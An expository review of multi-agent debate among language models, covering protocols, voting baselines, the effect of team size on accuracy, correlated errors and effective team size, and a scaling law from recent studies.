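# How the number of agents and the structure of their beliefs affect debate among language models

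## How a debate among language models works and how its quality is judged

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, each time estimating what is likely to come next. It chooses each piece partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Multi-agent debate uses this variation by having several agents answer a question separately, read each other's answers, and then answer again. An agent is a running copy of a model with its own prompt and message history. The agents may all run on one model (a same-model team) or on several (a mixed-model team), and the prompt may also give an agent a persona, meaning a character, profession or worldview to argue from. Researchers have tried the method on school mathematics, medical diagnosis, legal reasoning and fact-checking, and on political and moral questions that have no agreed answer. Two obvious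 ways to try to improve the results are to add agents and to give each agent a more structured set of beliefs.

### One debate, step by step

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes a transcript of two agents debating the value of 4 + 23 × 6 + 24 − 24 × 12, which is −122. Agents A and B in the table follow that transcript. Agent C is invented to give the vote something to decide.

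| | First answer (round 0) | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | −244 | −122 | −122 |
| Agent B | −122 | −122 | −122 |
| Agent C | −132 | −132 | −122 |

The agents first answer without seeing each other's responses. A gives a number without showing any working. B does the multiplications first, gets 138 and 288, and then adds and subtracts correctly. C does the same multiplications but gets 156 instead of 166 when adding 4, 138 and 24. A vote at this point would be a three-way tie.

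Next, a program adds the other two responses to each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer. Du and colleagues tell each agent to use the other opinions "carefully as additional advice". One such exchange and the revisions that follow it make up a round. In round 1, A's prompt includes a worked solution, and A applies the order of operations and gets −122, while C keeps its own answer. In round 2, C reads two responses that both end in −122 and changes its answer. The program then counts the final answers and returns −122.

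A's change and C's change look the same in the table, but C may have found its addition mistake or may have just gone along with the other two. The final vote would be the same either way. Much of the evidence on debate leaves the same uncertainty.

Papers number their rounds differently. The first answers are round 0 in the table but round 1 in Du and colleagues' figures, so the "two rounds" of their main experiments may contain only one exchange.

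### Where the protocol came from and how designs vary

The common protocol comes from a May 2023 paper by Du and colleagues, whose results are for a model that is now outdated. They ran three copies of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo on a hundred sums of this type. A single agent got 67.0% right, a majority vote among the agents 69.0%, and debate 81.8%. On a hundred school word problems the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%, each with a margin of error of about four points, so debate's lead over the vote on those problems could be chance. Researchers still use the protocol. *Who Convinced Whom?*, published by Batra, Thukral and colleagues in October 2026, also used three copies of one model, each reading all the others.

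*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, July 2026) is the best guide to the range of other designs. This survey reviewed 141 studies from 2023 to 2025 and found 151 distinct designs. The table gives the share of designs that use each option. Some designs compare several options and are counted more than once, and others don't specify which option they use.

| Choice | Commonest option | Alternatives |
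|---|---|---|
| Personas | none beyond the task prompt, 53.6% | written by hand, 28.5%; generated for the task, 17.9% |
| Models | same-model team, 81.5% | mixed-model team, 27.8% |
| Who reads whom | everyone reads everyone, 72.2% | a fixed network such as a chain or ring, 23.2%; separate groups, 3.3% |
| Order of speaking | all at once, 47.0% | one after another, 42.4% |
| What agents read | full messages, 86.1% | summaries, 10.6% |
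| Who decides | the agents together, 52.3% | a separate judge, 39.1% |

A persona can specify what an agent is supposed to know, how it argues, or which side it must defend. Persona prompts are often very short. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), each is "You are" followed by a description, such as "a nihilistic cryptographer who only trusts solutions verifiable by zero-knowledge proofs". Speaking order also matters because an early speaker can anchor later ones, but Motger and colleagues found that few studies control for this order.

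Debates reach a final answer in three main ways. The most common is a majority vote, which 46.4% of the 97 designs that state a rule use. Another 20.6% continue until all agents agree, usually with a cap on the number of rounds. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, uses a variant in which three agents with generated expert personas read the two latest turns and signal agreement or disagreement until enough of them agree. The third way is to use an adjudicator, a separate model that reads the exchange and decides which side won. In the debate over the sum, a majority vote could have ended the debate after round 1, whereas unanimity required round 2. An adjudicator able to check the arithmetic could have picked B's answer before any exchange.

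Motger and colleagues conclude that the field settled on its usual design by convention, without comparing it systematically with the alternatives. A design's high percentage in the survey is therefore little evidence that it works better.

Peer debate of this kind differs from debate in which two models try to persuade a weaker judge. The formal guarantees for judged debate assume optimal play and a specified judge, and *TRACE* (2026) notes that these guarantees do not extend to ordinary discussion among agents.

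### Independent voting, the baseline

When agents start a debate by answering separately, the most common of their first answers can be taken as the result without any discussion. This is independent voting, which *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) formally treats as a debate with zero rounds. When one model produces all the answers, the method is usually called self-consistency, after *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which has a model reason through the same problem several times and keeps the most common answer. The rationale is that a hard problem often has several routes to the right answer, while mistakes tend to scatter. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them will be right 78% of the time, without seeing each other's answers.

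Beating a single agent is therefore not enough to show that debating helps, since some or all of the gain may come from having several answers to count. In Du and colleagues' results, debate beat a single agent by eight points on the word problems, and the vote alone accounted for four of them. On the sums, the vote accounted for only two points out of almost fifteen. Choi and colleagues, working with later models on seven benchmarks, attribute most of the gain to voting.

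Debate and the vote must also use the same amount of compute. Three agents that debate for two rounds make nine calls to the model, three for first answers and six for revisions. If compute is counted in calls, the vote should therefore get nine samples, but Du and colleagues gave it three. Matching by tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) would usually give the vote still more samples, because debating agents must also read each other's messages.

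Batra and colleagues add another control, which they call reflection. The agents get the same question for the same number of rounds, but each sees only its own earlier answer. An agent may well improve just by reconsidering its answer, and reflection separates that effect from the effect of reading the other agents' answers.

### Accuracy and the quality of argument

When models debate an arithmetic problem, quality is measured by accuracy, the share of answers that match an answer key. Contested questions, such as whether free will exists, have no answer key. Giovannelli and Kent (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* that the real value of debate lies in these questions, where better reasoning can in principle defeat any position. If they are right, most of the published evidence comes from questions with an answer key, where debate is less valuable.

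In a good debate about free will, the arguments should be sound, with supported premises and conclusions that follow from them. The debate should consider a reasonable range of positions. Revisions should also be justified, meaning that an agent changes its view because an objection or a piece of evidence bears on the claim. A debate can meet one of these criteria and fail another, for example by covering every major position with poor arguments for each, or by developing one position very well without mentioning its rivals.

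Motger and colleagues observe that researchers use weaker measures for open-ended tasks, including the verdict of another language model. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of automated research, warns that debaters and a model that judges them share training data and blind spots, so the debaters can agree more and the judge can approve more without the answers becoming more correct.

*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) uses more specific measures. It tracks which facts survive a discussion and divides the number present both before and after by the number present at either time. If the agents start with ten facts between them and end with eight of those plus two new ones, the score is 8/12, or 0.67. Losing facts and introducing new ones both lower the score. The paper also measures how spread out the agents' positions are, using the entropy of their stances, which falls to zero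 when they all take the same side.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, looks instead at whether a group's reasons and conclusions fit together. The instrument is the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate a list of considerations, typically 20 to 40 statements, and rank a few policy options. For every pair of participants one computes how similar their ratings are (a rank correlation, ρ_C) and how similar their policy rankings are (ρ_P). Then

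DRI = 1 − 2 × the average of |ρ_C − ρ_P| over all pairs.

Two people who disagree about the considerations just as much as they disagree about the policies, with both correlations at −0.6, get the maximum score of 1. Two people who back nearly the same policies (0.9) for almost unrelated reasons (0.1) score −0.6. The index measures whether people share an understanding of how reasons lead to conclusions, so a group can get the highest score without ever agreeing. It does not measure whether the reasons are good, and a group could be perfectly consistent while relying on false premises.

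Flechtner applied this test to 1,980 five-agent discussions and measured civility and diversity separately. The discussions covered 12 topics from citizens' assemblies and used 11 configurations of frontier models. They were about as respectful and well justified as human ones, but the gains on the index were small and depended on the topic, and the groups began with roughly a third of the diversity of human assemblies. Scores for respect and justification alone would not have revealed either problem.

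Measuring whether agents influence each other is easier than measuring whether their answers improve. Batra and colleagues assembled 2,400 questions, 700 of which have no reference answer. On those 700, they measure only whether an agent changed its stance, which shows that a message had an effect but not whether the change was for the better.

### Why agreement is not a measure of quality

A program can detect agreement among agents without an answer key, but agreement is an imperfect substitute for accuracy. It is evidence that an answer is correct if the agents answer separately and make different mistakes. Once they have read each other's answers, they may agree only because one copied another.

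Du and colleagues give an example of a debate that ends in agreement on a wrong answer. A witness puts a concert audience at 48, which overstates the true number by 20%. One agent correctly divides 48 by 1.2 and gets 40. The other takes 20% off 48 and gets 38.4. In the next round, the first agent objects to the second agent's method but then uses it and answers 38. Both agents finish on 38.

Newer models also converge on wrong answers. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran a mixed-model team of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B on 4,158 professional-level multiple-choice questions. The agents' first answers differed on 1,963 of them. By round 3, the agents had unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of these disputed questions (23.9%). The share was 12.1% in mathematics and 34.8% in law. About 85% of all unanimous final answers were correct, so agreement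 did carry some information, but the agents had agreed from the start on more than half of the questions. A system that stops as soon as its agents agree will also accept their unanimous wrong answers.

Batra and colleagues' controls show that debate can increase agreement without making agents much more accurate. They tested three small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Three rounds of debate raised accuracy over the initial vote by about one percentage point on Qwen and Gemma, and by an inconclusive half point on Llama. Compared with reflection, debate also raised the share of questions with a unanimous wrong answer by between 3.1 and 7.4 points. The agents' errors had become more alike, which lowers the effective team size, the number of independent agents that would provide as much information as the actual team. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that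 debate removed nearly all disagreement within one round and that by round 3 every wrong decision was unanimous, so looking for a dissenting agent at the end would not have caught any errors.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) recommends reporting correct and wrong consensus separately when an answer key exists. Contested questions have no such key, and agents that converge on them may have worked through their differences or may have had few to begin with. *TRACE* treats convergence among agents running on the same model as close to uninformative unless something else supports it, such as outside adjudication, though it presents this as a modelling assumption and not as a theorem. Convergence can even be harmful if it removes positions that deserved a hearing.

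### The two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that more agents improve the outcome. Each new agent adds another first answer to count and another chance that an agent has the right idea or spots a mistake. This assumes that each new agent contributes something the others lack, which is far from certain when all of them are copies of one model.

The other hypothesis is that richer belief structures improve the outcome. In most debates an agent's beliefs exist only in the text of its messages. A belief structure is an explicit record of the agent's claims, definitions, evidence and confidence, and of how they depend on each other. If an objection defeats a definition, the agent can use the record to find the claims that rested on it, revise those and leave the rest alone. Giovannelli and Kent built a debate system around such records. The hope is that agents will then change their minds for better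 reasons, but a well-organized record can still contain bad arguments, so the gain has to be measured.

On questions with an answer key, a result supports either hypothesis if the debate is more accurate than independent voting on the same budget. On contested questions, it does so if the debate produces sounder arguments, a wider range of positions or better-justified revisions than one with fewer agents or less structure.

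## What happens to answers as agents are added

The case for adding agents starts with independent voting. If agents err independently and each is right 70% of the time on a question with two possible answers, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three agents, 84% with five and 90% with nine. If the vote breaks ties at random, two agents are no more accurate than one, and four are no more accurate than three.

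The same arithmetic can work against a larger team. On a question that each agent gets right only 40% of the time, three agents vote correctly 35% of the time, five 32% and nine 27%, because a larger group's vote is more likely to match the answer its agents most often give, even when that answer is wrong. On a test with equal numbers of these two kinds of question, accuracy would be 55.0% with one agent, 56.8% with three, 57.7% with five and 58.4% with nine. So even in the ideal case of independent errors, a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions may show only a small gain after the third agent.

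Experiments that vary the number of agents mostly find changes of about this size, and some find losses. Several also change something else, so the small effects are hard to attribute to the number of agents alone.

### Two to six agents

In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Du and colleagues' protocol with teams of every size from two to six, on 500 questions per task. Each team consisted of copies of one small open model. Llama 3.1 8B, a text model with 8 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), answered competition problems from the MATH collection. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also reads images, answered mathematical questions about pictures from the MathVista collection. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

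| Agents | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4 | 55.8 | 53.4 | 57.0 | 56.6 |
| MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.6 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that more agents generally improve performance. Six agents beat two on both tasks, by 16 questions out of 500 on MATH and 18 on MathVista. But four agents do no better than two on MATH, and five do slightly worse than two on MathVista, where nearly all the improvement appears when the sixth is added.

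A straight line fitted to each row rises by 0.76 percentage points per agent on MATH and 0.58 on MathVista. Each row has only five widely scattered values, so neither slope is distinguishable from zero. The entries also have no margins of error, and the standard error for an accuracy near 55% on 500 questions is about 2.2 percentage points. The results are consistent with either a small benefit from extra agents or none.

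Ties may explain some of the dips, since teams of three scored higher than teams of two or four on each task. Ties can't be the only cause, because an even-numbered team had the best MathVista score and a team of five had the worst.

The gain from expanding one agent to a small team looks more reliable, at least on MATH. A single Llama agent scored 48.4%, a team of three scored 7.4 points higher, and three more agents added only 0.8 points. On MathVista, a single agent scored 64.8%, or 66.6% when told to reason step by step, which leaves little room for a gain from the first few added agents.

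Li and colleagues suggest that adding agents helps because a larger team is more likely to include an agent with the right answer, who can then influence the others. Their review of 100 failed debates casts some doubt on this, since a correct agent is of little use if the others ignore it or the vote goes against it. In 65% of the failures, the agents reinforced each other's mistakes. In 17%, a correct answer came up but the final selection missed it.

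The gain may not depend on agents influencing each other either. Five debating agents scored 57.0% on MATH and 66.4% on MathVista, while a vote among five independent answers from the same models scored 56.8% and 67.0%. Voting therefore gained about as much over a single agent as debate did, with fewer model calls. Tests with properly matched budgets belong under the question of what exchanging arguments adds.

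### More agents or more rounds

Extra computation can also go into more rounds of discussion. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) varied the number of rounds and the number of agents separately, using Llama 3 8B and 330 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps of reasoning. They first used three agents and increased the number of rounds from one to ten, then used three rounds and increased the number of agents from one to ten. They ran every setting three times.

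Accuracy tended to rise slightly with more agents and fall slightly with more rounds. All the averages lie between 55% and 69%, and the trends are straight lines drawn through uneven results. At ten rounds, accuracy jumped despite the downward trend. The line for agents also includes the step from one agent to a team. If most of the benefit comes from that step, the line will slope upward even if the seventh or eighth agent adds nothing.

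*L-MAD* repeats the comparison on legal questions. Agents running on Qwen3-8B read one or more articles of the Japanese Civil Code and decide whether a statement follows from them. The experiment covers every combination of two to five agents and one to five rounds. Again, accuracy rises modestly with more agents and falls with more rounds. The score for each team size is an average over all five debate lengths, which avoids relying on one length but could hide a case where extra agents help in short debates and hurt in long ones. Each test set contains 73 to 109 questions, so one question changes accuracy by about one percentage point.

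One legal debate shows how an extra round can do harm. The agents had to judge the statement that someone who holds a property as security for a debt pays its management costs unless the contract provides otherwise. In the first round, all three correctly accepted it. In the second, one agent objected that the words about the contract don't appear in the article it had been reading, and the other two switched to the wrong answer. The prompt asks agents to critique earlier answers, and when they all agree on a correct one, they can only raise spurious objections.

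The agreement between these two studies is weaker evidence because their designs are so similar. Both generate an expert persona for each agent, let agents see only the last two turns, and usually have them discuss for three rounds before a vote. Each new agent therefore brings a new persona, which weakens both studies as tests of team size. If a fourth agent helps, the cause could be the additional answer or the additional kind of expert.

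Agents in Kaesberg and colleagues' default design also speak in turn. The first agent drafts an answer, and the others often just improve it instead of proposing their own. An added agent may therefore edit the existing answer without contributing an independent one. The researchers tested two changes while keeping the team at three. Making every agent write its own draft before reading anyone else's raised accuracy on StrategyQA by an average of 3.3 points. A stricter version, in which agents see only each other's solutions from the previous turn and don't exchange comments, raised it by 7.4 points.

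Whether a team helps depends heavily on the model. In the main tests of *L-MAD*, three agents with a final vote averaged 89.4% on Qwen3-8B, against 81.6% for one agent with a plain prompt. The team did worse than the single agent on Llama 3.1 8B (68.5% against 71.9%) and on the larger Qwen3-32B (85.2% against 89.2%). An obvious explanation for the Llama result is that weak agents accept each other's mistakes. The Qwen3-32B result suggests that a model that already does well alone has less to gain from a team and can still be talked out of correct answers.

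Kaesberg and colleagues saw something similar with Llama 3 70B. Its starting scores were much higher than the 8B version's, and three-agent discussion seldom beat a single agent that reasoned step by step. An upward trend in one small model is therefore weak evidence that a stronger model will show the same trend.

### More messages, more of them wrong

Every new agent gives the others another message to read, and some of those messages will be wrong. To reduce the effect of wrong messages, Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, have the agents rate the previous messages between rounds and remove the ones they judge incorrect before revising their answers. A version that uses less compute skips the rating and keeps only the message that the model generated with the most confidence.

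The method rests on a simple mathematical model of a debate with one exchange. An agent working alone is right with probability *p*. After reading the first answers, of which *N*ₑ are wrong, it is right with probability

e^(−α*N*ₑ),

where α measures how easily wrong messages mislead it. If no message is wrong, the agent is sure to be right, and each wrong message multiplies its chances by the same factor. The debate succeeds if more than half of the revised answers are right.

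Tian and colleagues infer that extra agents help on easy problems and hurt on hard ones. The claim about easy problems holds if the number of wrong messages stays low as the team grows, but a larger team will normally produce more of them. If each agent is right 70% of the time alone and α is 0.2, a value chosen for illustration, three agents produce 0.9 wrong messages on average and nine produce 2.7. The formula then gives a 90% chance of a correct majority after the exchange with three agents, but only 67% with nine. A plain vote among the same nine agents would be right 90% of the time. So under the model's own assumption, a big enough team will do badly even on problems its members usually solve.

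The experiments do not generally show such a collapse. Tian and colleagues tested teams of three to ten agents with one exchange of messages. They ran each setting five times, with 100 questions per run on the larger benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose as the team grew, with and without masking. Perhaps agents respond more to the share of messages that are wrong than to the number of wrong messages, in which case the formula underestimates how well large teams do. Or α may be small for this model.

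The version in which agents rate the messages was run with both three and six agents on the same model. With six agents, accuracy rose from 56.8% to 60.8% on MATH and from 89.0% to 93.6% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Judging by the spread between runs, these gains are roughly two and a half to three times their standard errors, which makes them some of the best evidence that adding agents improves accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, a set of harder multiple-choice questions from many subjects, accuracy rose one point, from 43.6% to 44.6%, which is well within the noise.

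Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the same family specialized in mathematics, instead got worse as agents were added. Tian and colleagues blame overlong outputs that made its reasoning fail. Its MATH score with masking fell from 71.2% with three agents to 62.8% with six, but its MMLU-Pro score rose from 35.0% to 66.2%. The 31-point gain probably came from some other difference between the runs, not from the three extra agents, particularly as a rival method with six agents on the same model scored 38.6%.

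The trouble with long outputs is related to how much the agents must read, which grows faster than the number of agents. If *N* agents each write a message of the same length and every agent reads every message, including its own, together they read *N*² messages per round. That is 9 messages for three agents, 36 for six and 100 for ten. Adding agents this way also lengthens each agent's prompt, so a drop in accuracy could come mainly from the longer prompts rather than from the quality of the extra opinions.

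### When the new agent is the best one

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tests team size with logic puzzles in which each character is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The agents work out who is who from the characters' statements. The standard team has three agents, one each on gpt-5-nano, qwen-turbo and gemini-2.5-flash-lite. To see whether a larger team does better, the researchers add a fourth agent, choosing the strongest one.

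The study's statistical analysis covers 745 debates and controls for puzzle difficulty, the accuracy of the first answers, and other factors. Each extra agent is associated with a rise of 6.6 percentage points in the share of characters identified correctly (p < 0.001). But the number of agents and the presence of the strongest agent change together, so the rise can't be attributed to group size. Controlling for the first answers removes only part of this problem, because a strong agent also contributes during the discussion.

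In the same experiments, when the majority was wrong, agents on gemini-2.5-flash still ended up with the right answer 34.4% of the time and those on gpt-5-mini 30.0%. For the weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the figure was as low as 3.6%. A newcomer can therefore correct a team's shared mistake if its model is strong, but a weak one will usually adopt the mistake.

Going from three agents to four also changes how the debate ends. The team decides each character's role by majority vote, and if there is no majority, a supervising model such as GPT-5 chooses. Three agents fail to produce a majority only if they pick three different roles. Four agents can also split two against two, which may bring in the supervisor more often. Some of the apparent benefit of the fourth agent could therefore come from the supervisor.

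Wu and colleagues seem undecided about how much team size matters. They call it one of the strongest predictors of success when they present the statistics, but list it among the factors with limited influence when they discuss them. A fairer test would add a copy of an existing agent, or an agent of average strength, and use the same tie-breaking rule throughout.

### A case where two agents beat five

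In *MADIAVE*, Huang and Caragea (2025) report that larger teams do worse. In their online shopping task, agents use a product's picture and title to infer something the text does not state, such as the shape of a piece of jewelry. The team-size experiment covers 1,610 products and uses GPT-4o, a stronger general model than the small open ones above.

The number of calls to the model varies in this comparison, although according to the paper it is fixed at ten. Each agent makes one call per round, and the paper counts the first answers as a round, so with two rounds, two agents make four calls and five agents make ten. The published scores do contain three pairs with equal numbers of calls.

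| Calls | Two agents | Larger team with two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.42% (two rounds) | none |
| 6 | 87.39% (three rounds) | 86.77% (three agents) |
| 8 | 86.90% (four rounds) | 85.22% (four agents) |
| 10 | 86.83% (five rounds) | 86.15% (five agents) |

Two agents did better in each pair, by 10, 27 and 11 products out of 1,610. The mistake about the budget doesn't explain the larger teams' lower scores. With two rounds each, five agents made two and a half times as many calls as two agents, so any advantage from extra calls would have favored the five, but they scored 1.3 points lower. Four agents did slightly worse than a single GPT-4o answering once, which scored 85.68%.

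These margins are small, though, and are only weak evidence. The paper reports two different scores for what should be the same setting of two agents and five rounds, with 87.91% in the headline comparison and 86.83% in the team-size experiment. That gap is larger than two of the three differences between team sizes. It seems to come from selection, because in each of the five product categories the headline score equals the best score that two agents reached at any number of rounds. The footwear score, for example, matches the two-round debate, and the home-goods score matches the three-round one.

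This matters for the comparison with voting as well. Ten independent answers from GPT-4o and a majority vote scored 86.69%. Against the headline figure, debate wins by 1.2 points. Against the 86.83% from the team-size experiment, it wins by 0.14 points, or about two products. (The category scores for that setting actually average 87.2%, so the paper may contain an arithmetic slip, but the lead would still be only half a point.)

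Huang and Caragea recommend two agents and two rounds as a default, arguing that larger committees add redundancy and noise. The advice is sensible for this task and model, since no setting with more agents or rounds did better. Showing that extra agents actually reduce accuracy would require repeated runs of each setting.

### Larger groups, and how much an extra agent is worth

None of these debates has more than ten agents, and larger groups may behave differently. Flint and colleagues found that collective bias, the tendency of a whole group to favor one option, changes non-linearly with group size. However, their agents play a coordination game instead of debating. Each tries to make the same choice as the others, and neither option is more correct. The result is a reason not to extrapolate from five agents to fifty, but it gives no estimate of how accurate fifty debaters would be.

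Debates usually use three agents, so results for small teams are easiest to compare from that starting point. Going from three agents to six added 0.8 points on MATH and 2.4 on MathVista in Li and colleagues' experiments. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, which used masking and Qwen2.5-7B, it added 4.0 points on MATH, 4.6 on GSM8K and 1.0 on MMLU-Pro. These gains amount to about 0.3 to 1.5 points per extra agent. The two studies that compared adding agents with adding rounds found slight upward trends, consistent with the lower part of this range. GPT-4o's score on shopping products fell by 0.6 points when the team grew from three agents to five, and the specialized mathematics model's results were too erratic to summarize.

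Adding agents beyond two or three generally brings a modest gain on some small models. The change from one agent to two or three is larger and more variable. Adding agents is usually a better use of computation than adding rounds. But voting alone could produce close to the same gain of a point or so per agent, and if every agent reads every other agent's answers, the amount of reading grows with the square of the number of agents.

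Adding agents helped stronger models less. The clearest gains came with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which make many errors that can be corrected. With GPT-4o, larger teams did no better than smaller ones, and with Qwen3-32B, even going from one agent to three did not help. No experiment here varied the number of copies of a current frontier model, so we don't know how much adding more copies of one would help.

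All of these tasks also have an answer key. On a contested question such as free will, a tenth agent might be useful because it raises a position the other nine missed, even if it would never change a majority vote. Accuracy scores don't measure this benefit. The benefit would still depend on the tenth agent raising a different position, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the effective team size can level off as agents are added.

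## Why additional agents stop adding evidence

The calculation for independent voters comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters choose between two options, err independently and are each right more than half the time, their majority vote becomes more accurate with each larger odd number of voters and approaches 100% accuracy. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time with three voters, 68.3% with five and about 98% with 101. When each voter is right less than half the time, like the agents who were right 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and a single voter does best.

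When a question has more than two possible answers, the right answer can win a large team's vote even if each agent gives it less than half the time, as long as every wrong answer is less common. Suppose each agent gets a sum right 30% of the time and gives any particular wrong number at most 5% of the time. A large team of these agents will almost always elect the right answer. But if each agent gives one particular wrong number 40% of the time, the team will almost always elect that number instead.

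The assumption that agents answer independently usually fails. A standard model of this failure has an opinion leader whom the voters sometimes follow, and *Bridging Dependence* (2026) relates this model to ordinary measures of correlation. Suppose that on 57% of questions every agent copies a leader who is right 60% of the time, and that on the rest the agents answer independently with the same accuracy. Three agents then vote correctly 62.1% of the time and five 63.6%. No team can pass about 77%, because on the copied questions thirty votes carry no more information than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a family of such rival results, in which a small group may be best or a very large one may still be fallible.

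### Effective team size

Even without a leader, a question that misleads one copy of a model will often mislead the others, because they all learned from the same text. The usual measure of this overlap is the correlation r between two agents' results, where each result is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The correlation is 0 if one agent's result doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together.

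The effective team size follows from r. For N independent agents who are each right with probability p, the share of correct votes has variance p(1 − p)/N. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (N − 1)r. The number of independent agents whose votes would vary by the same amount is therefore

effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

Survey statisticians use the same correction when they interview people from the same household or neighborhood, whose answers tend to be similar. Even a modest correlation between agents' answers greatly reduces the evidence a large team provides.

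| Agents | r = 0.2 | r = 0.57 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| no limit | 5.0 | 1.75 | 1.1 |

As N grows, the formula approaches 1/r. At r = 0.57, this limit is about 1.75 independent agents, and going from five agents to thirty adds about 0.2 of an independent agent.

However, two teams with nearly the same effective size can gain very different amounts from voting, because the formula matches the variability of the votes and not the accuracy of the majority. In the opinion-leader example, r is 0.57, and a large team gains 17 points over a single agent. On another test, each agent might be right 90% of the time on three-fifths of the questions and 15% of the time on the others. Average accuracy is again 60%, and r is almost the same at 0.56. But the majority gets nearly all the easier questions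 right and nearly all the harder ones wrong, so its accuracy never exceeds 61%.

### How much different models' errors overlap

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without debating, each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority label from 100 human annotators counted as correct. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges had an effective size of 2.18, compared with 1.96 for five judges.

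The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In a simulation, judges with the same error rates who voted independently reached about 94%. The nine real judges all agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them.

Some items are harder than others, which by itself makes errors coincide. To account for this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which the human annotators disagreed about equally. After shuffling, the average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty for humans explains little of the overlap. An item can still be hard for every model even if people find it easy. Some of the shared "errors" may also be defensible readings, since the test deliberately includes items that divide people.

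Models also overlap in which wrong answers they choose. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Correlated errors only partly explain the vote's lower score, because the vote also gave weak models the same weight as the best one.

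Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. These models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of their mistakes are ones that other models also make.

### A scaling law for debating teams

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) is the most detailed study of effective size in debate. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann's finding that people pulling on a rope each pulled less hard as their group grew. The comparison is only structural, since the problem with larger groups of agents is redundant answers, not reduced effort.

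The main experiments use Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B in teams of up to 30 copies. Smaller experiments add the larger Qwen2.5-32B, a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons at length before answering, and Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. The agents answer 724 difficult four-choice questions (MMLU-Hard), 1,017 school word problems with large numbers (GSM-Hard) and 198 four-choice graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). The debates follow the usual protocol, with two rounds of revision in which each agent reads all the others' responses.

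Bertalanič and Fortuna mainly measure a team's effective size by the spread of its final answers, computed as 2^H, where H is the entropy of the answers in bits. A unanimous team scores 1, a team split evenly between two answers scores 2, and thirty agents with thirty different answers score 30. This differs from the quantity in the formula, which concerns whether answers are right or wrong, but the researchers put both on the same scale.

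Their law lets the correlation change with team size:

r = c × N^(−β).

Here c sets the overall level of correlation and β sets how quickly it falls as agents join. If β is 0, the correlation stays the same at every size and the effective team size levels off at 1/c, which the paper calls a hard ceiling. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more and more slowly, roughly as N^β/c. If β is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to the number of agents. With c = 0.34 and β = 0.25, for example, going from 30 agents to 300 only about doubles the effective size, from about 5.8 to about 12.

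### What happens when the other agents' messages disappear

The study has two controls. Self-correction works like Batra and colleagues' reflection. Each agent gets the debate prompt with its own earlier output in place of the other agents' messages. In the noise control, the prompt instead contains real messages of similar length about different questions. The table gives the effective size of a team of 30 agents running on Qwen2.5-7B and, in brackets, the share of all questions on which the whole team agreed on a wrong answer.

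| Task | Debate | Self-correction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.12 (30%) | 1.21 (24%) | 1.37 (14%) |
| GSM-Hard | 1.79 (26%) | 6.10 (3%) | 6.44 (2%) |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.15 (48%) | 1.29 (35%) | 1.76 (11%) |

The difference between debating teams and the controls is largest on GSM-Hard. The effective size of debating teams hits a hard ceiling (c = 0.57, β close to 0), while in both controls it keeps growing, with β near 0.25. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this a crossing from one regime to another. They found the same crossing with Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, so it isn't specific to one model.

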